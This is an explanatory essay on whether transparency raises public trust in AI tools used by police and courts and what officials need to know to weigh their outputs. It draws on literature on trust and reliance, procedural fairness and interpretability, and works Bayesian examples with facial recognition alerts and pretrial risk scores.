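# Public Trust in AI Systems and What Front-Line Users Need to Understand to Rely on Them

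## The two claims and the terms they use

Police forces, courts and other public bodies use software, some of it artificial intelligence (AI), to help them make decisions about people. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant may see a computed estimate of the chance that the defendant will reoffend. A police officer may see a photograph that a program has matched to a face on camera. In both cases an official makes the decision with advice from the software, an arrangement specialists call decision support.

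Governments and researchers repeatedly make two claims about trust in AI systems. The first is that transparency (making information about a system available) gives its operators and the public more confidence in it. The second is that officials who act on a system's outputs must understand the system well enough to judge how much weight to give an output.

The first claim is about increasing trust, and the second is about getting the right amount of trust, which may be less than people have now. Writers often make the two claims together, as if they were one. Suppose a police force publishes tests in which its face-matching software often makes mistakes on dim footage, and its officers stop acting on night-time matches. Openness has failed by the standard of the first claim, because the officers trust the software less, but it has worked by the standard of the second, because they now trust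 it less where it is unreliable.

*Interpretable machine learning* (2020), a briefing from the UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, is an early official statement of the first claim. Machine learning is software that learns patterns from example data instead of following rules written by programmers. It is interpretable when people can understand how it reaches its outputs. The briefing lists improved trust as a benefit of interpretability, citing some research which found that explaining how a system reached an outcome can increase public confidence. It adds that the relationship is complex and depends on the use and the kind of explanation. It also warns that oversimplified explanations could give users "a false sense of understanding" and lead them to over-rely on the outputs. Such explanations raise confidence, as the first claim predicts, but make users worse at judging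 the outputs.

Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, give an example that isolates the second claim. A model answers a yes-or-no question and is right half the time, no better than chance. An explanation then reveals that its errors are concentrated in certain cases. For example, the model might be right nine times in ten for one group of cases and one time in ten for another group of the same size. Its overall accuracy is still 50 percent, but a user who knows the pattern can tell good outputs from bad ones, and so can follow the model in the first group and ignore it in the second. Jacovi and Miller therefore amend the usual statement that explanations exist to increase trust, adding that explanations exist just as much to increase distrust of a system that does not deserve trust.

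### From output to decision

To build a risk score, developers search records of past defendants for characteristics, such as age or earlier offences, that went along with reoffending or missing court. Someone then enters the same details for a new defendant, and the program returns a number or a category such as "high". The judge reads it alongside the charge and the lawyers' arguments, and may override it, that is, depart from what it recommends. The judge is the primary user, the person who receives the output at work and acts on it. The defendant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. The wider public includes possible victims and everyone else with an interest in safe and fair courts. None of these people can learn much from the number alone about how it was produced. *Explainable AI* (2019), a briefing from the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences,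 describes a tool that leaves out ethnicity but includes postcode, which can carry much of the same information.

Facial recognition software turns a face into a set of numbers, compares these with the numbers for faces on a list, and displays any candidate whose similarity passes a chosen threshold. The primary user is the officer, who compares the pictures and decides whether to stop, question or arrest someone. The decision subject is the person the officer stops, who may never have been on any list if the match is wrong. Live cameras also affect the public much more directly than a risk score does, because they scan everyone who walks past. How far the officer should believe a match depends partly on how few of those passers-by are on the list.

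The 2020 briefing does not cover chatbots, which came later, but the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind them. An officer can give a chatbot notes or a recording and get back a draft incident report, and a judge can ask for a summary of the parties' submissions. The officer or judge is the primary user, and the suspect, witness or party whom the text describes is the decision subject. The user gets fluent prose, with no score or threshold to query. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of military cadets, notes that AI errors are now often plausible falsehoods rather than obvious failures. A prosecutor and then a judge may read the officer's report and so rely on the chatbot indirectly, perhaps without knowing it, while the public sees an official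 document with a human signature.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude of willingness to depend on a system or institution whose failure would harm you. In their widely used 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, the engineers Lee and See define it as the expectation that something will help you achieve your goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Jacovi and Miller argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust, because they would not be harmed if the model failed. Surveys about court software have a milder form of this problem, because many respondents never expect to appear before a judge.

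Trustworthiness is whatever in a system makes it deserve trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. People can trust a bad system or distrust a good one. Jacovi and Miller call trust warranted only when the system's real quality causes it, which they test by changing the quality and checking whether the trust changes too. If an officer trusts a program because its screens look professional, that trust is unwarranted even if the program is excellent, because the screens would look just as good if its accuracy halved.

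Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, whatever one thinks of the system. Lee and See explain why people's reliance does not always match their trust. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or find that using it takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, someone with little trust in a tool may have to use it. Researchers still make this distinction; *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) separates accepting vulnerability (trust) from acting on advice (reliance). For the first claim, this means that even a well-measured rise in trust does not establish that anyone's decisions changed.

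A further question is whether the decisions improved. The term for this is appropriate reliance, which means following an output when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong, as far as the available information allows. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance and concludes that trust ratings do not reveal it. In most of these experiments, a participant answers a question, sees the AI's advice and may then revise the answer. Ten of the studies simply counted accepting wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting right advice as under-reliance. This method credits participants who already had the right answer with relying well on advice that changed nothing.

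Ten others used a method that considers only cases where the participant's initial answer and the advice disagreed. It measures how often participants switched when they began wrong and the advice was right, and how often they kept their answer when they began right and the advice was wrong. Someone who always defers gets a perfect score on the first measure and zero on the second, and someone who never switches gets the reverse, so the method rates neither as a good judge of advice.

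These measures suit some tools better than others. A face match is either right or wrong. A risk score of 70 percent is not wrong about a defendant who never reoffends, since it implies that three in ten such people will not. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have reoffended if released. A chatbot's draft can be accurate in one sentence and false in the next, so the user has to decide which parts to rely on.

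### How reliance goes wrong

Automation bias is following a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. It can mean acting on a bad output, or failing to act because no alarm sounded. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Not every such mistake is automation bias. Kahn and colleagues had cadets identify aircraft from pictures with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. They counted following wrong AI advice as automation bias only in rounds where the cadets could have checked the answer themselves. Without that condition, the label would also cover people who sensibly followed a reliable tool that happened to be wrong.

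Selective adherence is following a machine's output mainly when it agrees with what one already thought. For example, an officer who suspects a man takes a face match as proof, but would have blamed a bad camera angle if the software had found no match. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier research showing that people who agree with an AI's conclusion may scrutinize its reasoning less. If officers' suspicions follow a stereotype, selective adherence will lead to unequal decisions even when the software has equal error rates for every group.

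Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output even when the machine performs well. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked participants to act as a business school admissions officer and forecast how well real past applicants had done. In the first of their five studies, some of the 361 participants watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and learned the true result after each one. Everyone then chose whether to base a cash bonus on the model's next ten forecasts or on their own. The model forecast better, yet participants who had watched it were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them, and people forgave their own errors more readily than the model's.

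Rejecting a machine's output is not always the careful choice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected a computer identification of the aircraft as civilian. The case shows the harm that dismissing a correct output can do, but it is weaker evidence of a general dislike of algorithms because the crew was under extreme stress. Police and judges seem to err in opposite directions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites research in which police followed incorrect advice they were free to ignore, while American judges regularly departed from algorithmic advice, typically for the worse.

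### Four things called transparency

The Royal Society found that writers use "transparent", "explainable" and "interpretable" inconsistently. "Transparency" alone can refer to at least four different acts, and each would look different for each tool.

| What people learn | Risk score | Facial recognition match | Chatbot draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a tool is in use | The defendant hears that the judge saw a score | Signs tell passers-by that cameras are scanning faces | A note on the report says that software wrote the first draft |
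| How it works | The factors and the weight of each | How the software compares faces, who is on the list, what threshold applies | Which model it is, and what instructions and material it received |
| How well it performs | The share of people at each score who later reoffended | Rates of false and missed matches, by group and by lighting | How often drafts include statements that the source material does not support |
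| Why it gave this output | Two missed court dates raised this person's score | The parts of the face that counted most toward this match | The moment in the recording behind each sentence |

An organisation can do any one of these without the others. A police force that puts up signs has disclosed its cameras but not how often they are wrong. Any of the four might be enough for the first claim, because any of them might reassure people. The second claim requires more, because a judge who knows only that a score exists, or can recite its formula, still cannot tell how often people with that score reoffend.

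Jacovi and Miller compare two reasons for trusting a doctor. One doctor cites respectable studies for a diagnosis, and another has a long history of correct diagnoses. Publishing how a tool works, or explaining one output, gives users the first kind of reason, but it helps only those who already have some idea of what good reasoning on the question looks like. A layperson can follow every branch of a small decision tree on a specialist question and still not know whether to believe it. Performance figures give users the second kind of reason, but they are useful only to the extent that the test resembles the job, so accuracy on passport photographs is weak evidence of accuracy on night-time street footage.

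Explanations of a single output can mislead. One common technique highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the result. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the result to change. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology gives the example of a refused loan applicant who learns what income would have secured approval. For complex systems, developers sometimes build a second, simpler model that imitates the first and explain that one instead. The Royal Society cautions that the resulting explanation can be plausible but may not reflect how the original system works.

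The four acts may also affect trust in different ways. Participants in the admissions experiment lost confidence in a good model when they saw its performance information in a vivid form, case by case. By contrast, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) starts from the premise that people avoid algorithms partly because they cannot see how the algorithms work, so a more transparent model might make them more willing to use it.

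## Arguments that openness earns trust, and the objections

The usual argument that openness earns trust has three steps. Openness lets outsiders check a system, their checks expose its faults, and people then have a reason to trust a system that passes. Any of these steps can fail even if the others hold.

Facial recognition software connected to a camera outside a railway station flags a passer-by as resembling a woman on a list of suspected thieves, and a nearby officer receives both pictures on a phone. In one version of this example, the police force has explained how the software compares faces, who is on the list and how similar two faces must be to trigger an alert, but not how often alerts are wrong. In the other, the force has reported that one alert in five picks out the wrong person, but has revealed nothing about how the software works.

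### Checking from outside

The argument that openness earns trust was tested in New York City, where the medical examiner's office used a program to analyse samples that mixed several people's DNA. Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, describe how a federal judge, unusually, ordered the office to disclose the program's source code. Concerns about the program's accuracy came to light, and the office later stopped using it. In 2019 a New York trial judge ruled that relying on such evidence had been an error, noting estimates that the risk of a wrong conclusion exceeded 50 percent when a sample held DNA from four or more people. Openness exposed the program's faults and deservedly reduced trust in it. The case therefore supports a narrower claim than officials usually make, that openness should raise trust only in systems that hold up under scrutiny.

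Passing a test is stronger evidence that a system is sound when a faulty system would be more likely to fail it. If a sound system would certainly pass and a faulty one would pass half the time, a pass should move someone from even odds that the system is sound to two to one. If a faulty system would pass nine times in ten, the odds rise only to ten to nine. This is why it matters who does the checking. In 2022 New York's highest court accepted evidence from a different DNA program whose code was secret. The court acknowledged that the developer had taken part in many of the studies validating the program, but found the evidence of reliability strong enough. Garrett and Rudin think such rulings assume too readily that someone has shown the software to be accurate.

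At the railway station, explaining how the software works without giving an error rate breaks the argument at its second step, because nobody has yet looked for faults. A general description doesn't let outsiders look for them either. Garrett and Rudin point out that an independent evaluation needs the model's actual formula and perhaps the data behind earlier tests. Giving an error rate without explaining how the software works creates a problem at the first step. Somebody has tested the software, but outsiders can't repeat the test unless the force lets them run their own photographs through it. Otherwise, they have to rely on whatever reason they have to trust the tester.

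### Fair procedure

Another argument, which does not depend on checking, comes from procedural fairness theory, developed by the American psychologist Tom Tyler largely through research on police and courts. According to the theory, people judge an authority by how it treats them as well as by what it decides. They accept an unwelcome decision more readily if they had a chance to speak and if the official seemed neutral, respectful and well-meaning. Openness matters on this theory because people need to see a procedure to recognise that it is fair. Deeks (2019) similarly argues in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that opaque algorithms can undercut people's sense of fairness and trust, particularly when a government uses them.

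Suppose the officer stops the passer-by, tells her that a camera flagged her, shows her both pictures, listens to her answer and explains how to complain. The theory predicts that she will resent the stop less than if the officer had only demanded her name. Experimenters have since tested this kind of prediction. If she knows that the camera scans everyone alike and that a person compared the pictures, she may well accept the stop as fair without knowing the error rate. But she would accept it just as readily if nineteen alerts in twenty were wrong. By Jacovi and Miller's test of warranted trust, her acceptance is unwarranted because it would not change if the software got worse.

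The argument fails at its first step if she is told only the error rate. She learns that one alert in five is mistaken, but not who compiled the list or what counts as a match, so she cannot tell whether the procedure was fair.

People can also find a procedure unfair when they can see how it works. *The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI* (De Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen, 2022) describes SyRI, a Dutch system that combined personal data from many public agencies to look for fraud and flagged entire neighbourhoods as suspicious. Officials could explain how it selected groups, but people objected to the selection itself, because anyone might be investigated without having done anything. The paper concludes that explanation may raise or lower trust. Live facial recognition is open to the same objection, and explaining more clearly how a camera scans every passer-by could well increase opposition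 to it.

### Information that people cannot assess

The philosopher Onora O'Neill rejects both the usual means of raising trust and the aim itself, though she considers trust important. *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002), a set of excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, opens with Confucius's advice that a ruler who cannot keep weapons, food and trust should give up trust last. But in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017), a British Academy briefing written with a banker, she argues that aiming simply for more trust would be foolish. The fraudster Bernie Madoff took billions of dollars from hundreds of people over almost two decades, and more trust would not have helped them. In Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she similarly argues that an audit is not worth having if it encourages people to trust the untrustworthy.

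O'Neill wants people to place trust well, trusting those who deserve it and mistrusting those who do not. To do that, they need evidence of honesty, competence and reliability. She grants that disclosure gives institutions some incentive to meet the standards expected of them, but calls it "only a matter of putting content in the public domain". People with little time or expertise often cannot find the content, understand it or assess it. The last of these problems is the hardest to fix. A passer-by might find and understand the force's technical report, including a statement that the developer tested the software on ten thousand faces, and still not know whether the test conditions resembled those outside a station on a wet evening.

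If O'Neill is right, the checking argument fails for most of the public, because outsiders cannot check. Her objection is strongest against publishing how a system works. It is weaker against publishing error rates, since anyone can understand that one alert in five is wrong, although a passer-by still has to take the force's word for the figure. O'Neill would prefer what she calls actual communication, backed by an institutional culture that expects staff to do more than comply with the law.

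Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency you can trust*, reach a similar position from European data protection law, which requires organisations to tell people how they process personal data. Such rules put the burden on individuals, who must understand the risks and challenge decisions themselves. Felzmann and colleagues suggest treating transparency as communication between a provider and a user, whose value depends on whether the user already considers the provider trustworthy. This nearly reverses the first claim. If people discount whatever a distrusted police force publishes, disclosure will raise trust least where officials most want it to.

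A partial answer to O'Neill's objection is that most people do not need to check for themselves. The New York public did not have to read the DNA program's code, because it was enough that a few people who could read it did. Defence experts, journalists and academics can check facial recognition systems in the same way, and a passer-by can rely on their verdict much as she relies on a building inspector's. This works only if she has some reason to trust the people who did the checking, so she needs to know who they are, who paid them and whether they were free to publish unfavourable results.

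Disclosure can also serve the organisation that makes it. Klenk (2023) discusses an argument that revealing how an algorithm works may normalise behaviour that benefits its operators, and that this can amount to manipulation when the operators are much more powerful than the people affected. For example, a police force might announce that its cameras make fewer mistakes when people look up and take off their hats. Innocent passers-by would then have a reason to make themselves easier to scan, to avoid a false match. The announcement would be true and useful to them, but it would also make surveillance more effective without anyone's agreement.

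### Trusting machines and trusting institutions

The phrase "trust in AI" may not fit O'Neill's standards. Face-matching software can perform its task well and consistently, but it makes no promises and so can be neither honest nor dishonest. Many philosophers follow Annette Baier, who observed in the 1980s that people feel betrayed when someone they trusted lets them down, but only disappointed when a device fails. On this view, people can trust one another and their institutions, but can only rely on machines. Engineers such as Lee and See use "trust" more loosely, to cover an operator's expectation that a machine will help.

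The stricter usage changes what would count as evidence for the first claim. After a false match, the woman at the station wants to know whether the police force chose the software carefully, whether it reported the errors truthfully, and whether it will delete her picture. She would learn none of this from an account of how the software works, and she can learn something from an error rate only if she already believes the people who published it. A force could disclose both and still ignore every complaint.

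This view has limits. Trust in a police force does not remove the need to test its software, because an honest force can buy a bad product in good faith. It is better to treat the institution's conduct and the tool's performance as separate questions than to combine them in a single rating of how much people "trust AI".

### Experts under observation

In her Reith Lectures, O'Neill also argued that people who know their words will become public may massage the truth. Nguyen (2022), in *Transparency is Surveillance*, develops this into a broader argument about experts. Public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts. But non-experts cannot assess many of an expert's real reasons, either because doing so takes training or because the reasons rest on a practised perception that the expert cannot put into words. A skilled paediatrician, for instance, can tell at a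 glance that a baby needs urgent attention. The demand for transparency therefore pushes experts towards reasons that outsiders can follow, which distorts what experts say or do.

In the mildest distortion, which O'Neill described, experts act as before and invent acceptable reasons afterwards. If overseers can verify those reasons, experts may instead limit themselves to actions they can defend in public. In the worst case, they adopt the public measure as their own goal. Nguyen's examples mostly involve simple numbers. The website Charity Navigator long rated charities largely on how little they spent on overheads, which looked sensible to donors but pushed charities to run with too few staff. The US State Department rates countries' efforts against sex trafficking partly by counting arrests and convictions. A country that reduces trafficking by reducing poverty will convict fewer traffickers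 and so score worse on this measure.

At the station, the argument concerns the officer more than the software. Suppose an experienced officer looks at the two pictures and feels sure they show different women, but cannot say why. If the force has to publish a reason for every alert an officer rejects, this officer might write "ears differ" without having looked at the ears. A more cautious colleague might stop rejecting matches unless they could name a feature that differed, and a third officer might start looking only at the similarity score.

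This would be a loss only if officers have the skill in the first place, which is the most doubtful step of the argument here. A hunch about a face may reflect long practice or a stereotype, and the officer may be unable to tell which. Nguyen accepts that unspoken judgment leaves room for both expertise and hidden bias, and that transparency restricts both. He cites Jeremy Bentham's case for open government, which assumed that power corrupts officials, and agrees that close surveillance is justified when the stakes are high and there is good reason to suspect abuse. The power to stop people in the street seems to meet both conditions.

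Nguyen's objection, unlike O'Neill's, applies more strongly to publishing the software's error rate than to publishing how it works. Describing how the software compares faces doesn't affect the officer's own reasoning, so the objection doesn't apply. But a published false-alert rate gives the force a target, which it can meet by requiring a closer resemblance before the software raises an alert. The software will then miss more of the people the force is looking for. Publishing the rate of missed matches as well would show this trade-off.

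Nguyen notes that transparency aimed at fellow experts does less damage than transparency aimed at the public. Independent specialists could examine the officers' decisions and the software's errors without reducing either to one number. But approval from other police specialists would not reassure people who distrust the police in general.

### Insight or a track record

O'Neill and Nguyen are mainly concerned with what the public sees. The second claim is about the officer or judge who acts on a tool's output. The dispute here is over whether they must understand how the tool works or only need good evidence that it works.

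Garrett, a law professor, and Rudin, a computer scientist, say users must understand an AI system. They want models to be interpretable, so that people can follow how they work. They distinguish this from transparency, which means the developer shares the model's formula. A public formula may be too complicated for anyone to follow, and a company can show the reasoning behind one prediction while keeping the full model secret. They also don't count a black box, a model that people cannot follow, as interpretable just because a second program explains it.

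Garrett and Rudin argue that criminal justice data is incomplete and full of errors, and that officials can catch such errors only if they can see how the data led to the result. They give an example of a complete model for predicting whether someone will be rearrested within two years. It predicts rearrest for anyone with more than three prior crimes, for men aged 18 to 20, and for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior crimes. Suppose a clerk has typed five prior crimes for a 40-year-old who has one. A judge who knows the rule can see that the prediction depends entirely on the number of prior crimes and can check that number against the file, while a judge who sees only a high score has no reason to check it.

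Interpretable models would still be hard to justify if they predicted less accurately, but Garrett and Rudin deny that they do. They report that the short rule above predicts as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score with a secret formula that may use as many as 137 pieces of information. In their view, courts have tolerated secret models because they wrongly believed these were more accurate. They want a presumption in favour of interpretable models in criminal cases and would require the government to justify any exception.

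This evidence is strong for risk scores, which draw on a few facts about a person's age and record. It applies less easily to the railway station, because facial recognition generally relies on neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of calculation. Garrett and Rudin themselves write that this layering makes such models hard to understand and also gives them their predictive power. There may be no rule for recognizing faces that is short enough to print on a card.

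Deeks accepts that explanations can reduce accuracy and wants judges to decide, case by case, which ones are worth having. She expects their decisions to form a body of precedent, with different requirements for different audiences. Some of these explanations try to reproduce a model's reasoning. Others describe the data behind the model, how its makers tested it and how it performed on new cases, without revealing its inner workings. An error rate is therefore a kind of explanation in her sense. In a trial that followed the station stop, a court might require test results from the police force and let the defence see which other faces the software had proposed. The plan is weak because it depends on judges wanting explanations. Garrett and Rudin find that judges have mostly allowed police and prosecutors to use opaque tools, as the Wisconsin Supreme Court did for a sentencing score in *State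 v. Loomis*.

The case for relying on a good record alone comes mostly from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century though it is still uncertain how it works. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. When causes are poorly understood, careful testing is often better evidence than a plausible explanation.

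Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, develop this idea into a theory they call computational reliabilism. A doctor may believe an algorithm's result if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They name four sources of evidence for reliability: tests against known solutions and experimental data, analysis of whether results merely reflect the model's simplifying assumptions, the record of past successes and failures, and the judgment of experts. They add that explanation tools alone cannot justify belief in a result, because a second program that explains the first may be just as opaque, and the user then needs a reason to believe it too. This is a good argument against explanations added afterwards, but it does not apply to Garrett and Rudin's proposal, because a model that people can read needs no second program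 to explain it.

Even a reliable prediction does not determine what its user should do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that predicts a dangerous infection in premature babies. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to be safe, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both responses to the prediction are reasonable. Similarly, an officer with a reliable match must decide whether to watch, approach or arrest. Durán and Jongsma repeat in *Response to our reviewers* that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for trust, and they want clinicians to know the limitations of the models they rely on.

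Their critics reply that reliability may not last. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine an algorithm that has learned to expect severe cancers in a district with a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may go on diagnosing severe cancers there, and patients may have unnecessary operations. A facial recognition camera moved from a bright station entrance to a dim underpass poses the same problem, because its published error rate was measured under conditions that no longer apply. Véliz and colleagues also warn that opaque tools can hide value judgments. Deciding how similar two faces must be to trigger an alert is one such judgment, since it determines how many innocent people the police will stop for each wanted person they find.

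A case from medicine supports both sides. A neural network trained to predict deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was correct, but only because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ratings to decide who could safely go home would have endangered asthma patients. Someone who could see how the model treated asthma would have spotted the problem, which supports Garrett and Rudin. A defender of track records can answer that the model was accurate at the task it was tested on, and that the mistake would be using it for a different one. Both points are good reasons for caution, and both apply to a police force that tested its software on passport photographs.

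If the officer at the station knows how the software works but not its error rate, the reliabilist argument gives no grounds for trusting it. The officer might notice that a picture is too blurred for the software to handle, but can't tell how far to believe a match from a clear one. With the error rate alone, the officer knows how much weight an average alert deserves but may fail to notice that this alert is far from average. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the arguments in medicine, finds a convincing case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical tool that nobody can explain. One reason to draw the line there is that a human user may have other ways to catch a mistake. The officer can compare the two photographs, however imperfectly, without knowing anything about the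 software. A judge with a risk score can't check in advance whether the defendant will reoffend. Before deciding, the judge can catch only mistakes in the record or in how the score uses it, and to find those the judge has to see how the score was produced.

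## What a user must know to weigh an output

The share of a camera's alerts that pick out the wrong person depends on how many wanted people walk past as well as on how good the software is. If police at a railway station report that one alert in five is wrong, an officer would be wrong to assume that an alert from a camera anywhere else is also 80 percent likely to be right.

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, separates these two influences. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so that a probability of 20 percent becomes odds of one to four. The rule is:

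posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before anyone looks at the output. For a face match, the claim is "this person is on the list", and the prior odds come from the base rate, which is the share of passers-by who are on the list. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence as how many times more often the output appears when the claim is true than when it is false. An output with a ratio of 1 appears equally often either way, so it should not change anyone's mind. The posterior odds are the odds after taking the output into account.

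### Face matches

In a hypothetical example, a camera scans 10,000 faces, 5 of which belong to people on a watchlist. The software flags 80 percent of the people on the list and one in every 1,000 others. It therefore produces 4 true alerts and about 10 false ones, so only about 29 percent of its alerts are correct.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The prior odds are 5 to 9,995, or roughly 1 to 2,000. The likelihood ratio is 80 percent divided by 0.1 percent, which is 800. Multiplying them gives odds of 800 to 2,000, or 2 to 5, which is a probability of 29 percent.

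Now suppose that 50 of the 10,000 people are on the list. The same software finds 40 of them and still raises about 10 false alerts, so 80 percent of its alerts are right, which matches the figure the force reported.

| Invented case | Listed people among 10,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few listed people | 5 | 4 | About 10 | 29% |
| Many listed people | 50 | 40 | About 10 | 80% |
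| Few listed people, stricter threshold | 5 | 3 | About 1 | 75% |

In the last row, the force has set a stricter threshold, so the software flags only 60 percent of listed people and one in 10,000 others. Each alert is much more likely to be correct, but the software misses two wanted people instead of one.

A supplier could truthfully advertise the software in the first two rows as correct for 99.9 percent of people who are not on the list. This means that 99.9 percent of unlisted people pass without an alert, but an officer could easily think it means that an alert is 99.9 percent likely to be right. The officer needs to know what share of alerts are for people on the list. When nearly everyone who walks past is unlisted, even a tiny error rate can produce more false alerts than true ones.

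An average can also hide large differences between alerts. In the case with 50 listed people, suppose half of the listed faces and half of the unlisted faces pass in good light, and the rest in poor light. The software might produce 24 true alerts and 1 false one in good light, and 16 true and 9 false in poor light. The overall figure is still 80 percent, but an alert is 96 percent likely to be right in good light and only 64 percent likely in poor light. An officer who has only the average will trust poor-light alerts too much and good-light alerts too little.

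The prior odds are usually the hardest part to know, since nobody can count the wanted people in a crowd. A force can avoid estimating them by recording how every alert at a given site turned out, because the share that proved right is the posterior probability for that site. The record has to be local and recent, though, and it omits the wanted people the software missed.

A 29 percent chance may justify politely questioning someone but not arresting them, and police who treated a match as an identification have arrested innocent people.

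### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying by a likelihood ratio is valid only if the output is new evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a judge reads a defendant's criminal record and puts the risk of reoffending at 20 percent. The judge then sees a "high" score from a program. The program gives this score to 60 percent of people who reoffend and 20 percent of those who do not, so the likelihood ratio is 3. The judge multiplies odds of 1 to 4 by 3, gets 3 to 4, and raises the estimate to 43 percent.

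But the program calculated the score from the same criminal record. It gives all defendants with identical records the same score, whether or not they will go on to reoffend, so the score cannot separate the two groups. For someone who has already taken full account of the record, the likelihood ratio is therefore 1 and the answer stays at 20 percent. The ratio of 3 was correct for a judge who had not read the record.

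Risk scores used in practice rely heavily on information that judges also read. Moore's *Algorithms for High-Stakes Decisions*, a presentation to New Mexico legislators, describes the Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use before trial. It has nine factors, including the defendant's age, pending charges, earlier convictions and missed court dates, and a judge who has the file open has probably seen all nine.

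Such a score can still be useful, because the judge may have misread the record and a formula fitted to thousands of cases may weigh it better. If 30 percent of people with this score reoffend, a judge who trusts the formula more than their own reading should move from 20 percent towards 30. That replaces one reading of the record with a better one. Multiplying, which gives 43 percent, wrongly treats the two readings as independent evidence. Radiologists have made a similar mistake with AI predictions.

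Many scores combine information the user already has with information that is new to them. The Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool, which staff use to advise judges on releasing defendants, draws eight of its twelve items from an interview. These include whether the defendant has a phone, pays towards the rent and has ever had treatment for mental health problems. A judge may not know these things, so the score can add to what the judge knows. If the new information has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, an estimate of 20 percent rises to 27 percent. A judge can't make even a rough adjustment like this without knowing what went into the score.

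When the officer at the station compares the two pictures, the check is less independent than it feels, because the software selected that pair for their resemblance. Suppose officers say "same person" for 90 percent of true alerts and 30 percent of false ones. Their agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability in the first row of the table from 29 to 55 percent. If the faces in false alerts look so alike that officers accept 90 percent of those too, their agreement leaves the probability at 29 percent.

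### What a category label hides

Judges often see a category instead of a probability. The Pretrial Justice Institute's *Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool (CPAT) Administration, Scoring, and Reporting Manual* (2013) has staff add up points for the tool's twelve items and place the defendant in one of four categories. It gives two success rates for each category, one for public safety and one for appearing in court. Subtracting each from 100 percent gives the failure rate.

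| Category | Points | Failed on public safety | Missed court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–17 | 9% | 5% |
| 2 | 18–37 | 20% | 15% |
| 3 | 38–50 | 31% | 23% |
| 4 | 51–82 | 42% | 49% |

The highest-risk category therefore has a public safety rate of 58 percent, so most people in it did not endanger public safety as the manual measures it. *Requirement 4*, from a set of standards for risk tools by the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profit groups, warns that users naturally expect categories to be similar in size and to cover the whole range of risk. On a five-point scale, they may take the top level to mean a risk of 80 to 100 percent. For a federal pretrial tool with five levels, only 35 percent of defendants at the top level missed court or were rearrested.

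Moore asks, "How much risk, and risk of what?" In Colorado, any new court filing, however minor, lowers the "public safety rate", but a judge could easily think the rate measures violence. Terranova and Ward (2020), in *Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool Validation Project Final Report*, matched the tool's scores with what happened to defendants released in 2015 and 2016. Police arrested 29 percent of them for something new but only 1.6 percent, or 51 people out of 3,124, for a violent offence. The tool was not measurably better than chance at predicting which 51. Because the base rate is so low, even a score with a likelihood ratio of 3 for violence would raise the probability only to about 5 percent.

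Terranova and Ward found that the Colorado tool predicted new arrests or missed court dates a little better than chance. A common measure of this is the probability that a randomly chosen person with a new arrest or missed court date had a higher score than a randomly chosen person with neither. For the Colorado tool this probability was 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

People with the same label can also differ in risk. Category 2 held 37 percent of the defendants in the study, and those with 18 to 28 points were less likely to be rearrested or miss court than those with 29 to 37. The difference by housing status in the top category was larger. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Colorado calculated from the study that nearly 79 percent of homeless people in that category completed pretrial release successfully, against 51 percent of people with housing (letter attached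 to Flynn, 2021, *Order Vacating Administrative Order 2018-01 (Bond Guidelines)*). A judge who applied a single rate to the whole category would greatly overestimate the risk from homeless defendants. Flynn, a Colorado chief judge, cited the ACLU's claims of unfairness to Black and homeless people when he withdrew local bail guidelines that used the tool.

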